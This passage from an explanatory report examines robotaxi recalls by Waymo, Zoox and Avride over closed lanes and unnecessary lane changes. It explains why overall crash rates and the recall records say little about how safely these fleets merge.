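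Waymo filed its recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, along with a separate one about junctions where police officers direct traffic by hand. It said the recalls were meant "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates closed freeway lanes" and these junctions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo described the circumstances as unusual, reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, and was still working on a remedy.

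Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA is investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had deployed a remedy. As with closed lanes, a software update did not stop the behaviour. A completed recall is therefore evidence that a company installed new software, but whether the behaviour has stopped can be judged only from later driving.

### Zoox and unnecessary lane crossings

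Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled 332 systems in December 2025 because its vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions. The case began on 26 August, when a robotaxi made a wide right turn, partly entered the opposing lane and stopped there. By 5 December Zoox had found 62 unnecessary crossings, about four a week, none of which led to a collision.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) is valuable because it includes the causes Zoox identified, among them mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Each can lead a vehicle to change lanes for a bad reason, before any gap has been judged. For example, if the software labels a car waiting at a traffic light as double-parked, it will treat the lane as blocked and plan to go round. Even a perfect gap classifier could then approve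 the unnecessary lane change, because it judges only the gap.

Zoox fixed some of the causes with an update on 7 November and others with one on 19 December, almost four months after the first event. The fixes took that long partly because several unrelated causes produced the same visible behaviour.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's overall crash record, as the company reports it, looks much better than its record with closed lanes. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars' involvement in serious crashes is 95% lower than that of human drivers. The recalls do not contradict this figure, because the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes and Zoox's 62 crossings caused no collisions and so would not count toward a crash rate.

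An overall crash rate is also a poor measure of how safely a fleet merges. By the higher of the estimates from US police reports, about 10 of every 100 crashes that human drivers have involve a vehicle that was merging or changing lanes. A fleet with 70% fewer crashes would have 30 instead of 100, but it could still have 10 lane-change crashes, as many as human drivers, if its other crashes fell from 90 to 20. Nothing suggests that Waymo's record is like this, but an overall rate could not rule it out. A rate for serious crashes, like the one Waymo gives, is even less sensitive to merging, since only 1.7% of the vehicles in fatal crashes were merging or changing lanes.

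A breakdown by crash type would help judge a merge predictor only if it recorded which vehicle changed lanes. "Sideswipe" covers both an automated car moving into a pickup and a pickup moving into an automated car, and the Dallas crash began with two vehicles entering the same lane. The relevant rate is the number of crashes in which the automated vehicle was changing lanes, divided by the number of lane changes it made. Miles driven are a poor substitute for lane changes because a car can cover many miles while avoiding every difficult merge.

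Freeway merges need separate figures because Waymo's freeway service has been limited. Passengers could not take freeway trips in eight of its 13 operating areas, and Waymo suspended freeway driving for more than five weeks in May and June before the November halt. A short freeway record can also look perfect by chance. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the police-reported figures imply about one lane-change crash for every 6 million miles. A fleet as safe as the average human driver would have an 18% chance of covering 10 million miles without a lane-change crash. That chance falls to 5% at about 17 million miles, and the distance would be longer on freeways, where crashes per mile are rarer than on city streets.

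In the US data, the number of reports can differ from the number of crashes. NHTSA's summary of the Avride case lists 18 reports for 16 crashes because three of the reports share one crash number and are evidently versions of the same report. Avride's chronology refers to 21 incidents in the same investigation. The reports rely on the company's description of each crash, and the published versions omit places and exact dates, so they are difficult to match with traffic data or software releases.

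### Which part of the software failed

The three companies differ in how much they disclose about causes.

| Recall | Cause given by the company | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Avride, August 2026 | Inaccurate sideways manoeuvres made "with high confidence" in certain scenarios | Detection, prediction or planning |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Failure to recognise construction zones, or too much weight on avoiding other hazards | Detection, or the planner's priorities |
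| Zoox, December 2025 | Mislabelled vehicles, route changes, badly executed manoeuvres near junctions | Detection, routing and planning |

Waymo left the cause field on its form blank, and its explanation comes from the defect description. None of the three companies names a merge classifier. The recalls are therefore weak evidence about any particular prediction method, and the Avride crashes do not prove that decision trees or neural networks fail at merging.

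Avride's phrase "high confidence" may refer to the probability that a manoeuvre is safe. If so, a more cautious threshold would not have helped much, because a system that is 99% sure that a bad merge is safe would make it at any cost ratio below 99. Avride added restrictions that apply however confident the software is, as one would expect if the confidence was unreliable. The phrase could also refer to the detection of other vehicles, in which case a calibrated merge predictor would have responded correctly to false information about the road.

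Investigators could use the vehicle's log to distinguish these explanations for a crash like the one in Austin. If the log contains no pickup until the moment of contact, the sensors or the tracking software failed. If it contains the pickup and a forecast that its driver would brake, the prediction was wrong. If the forecast already had the two paths crossing, the planner failed to respond to a correct forecast. Crash reports would be much more useful for judging predictors if they included log data from the few seconds before contact.
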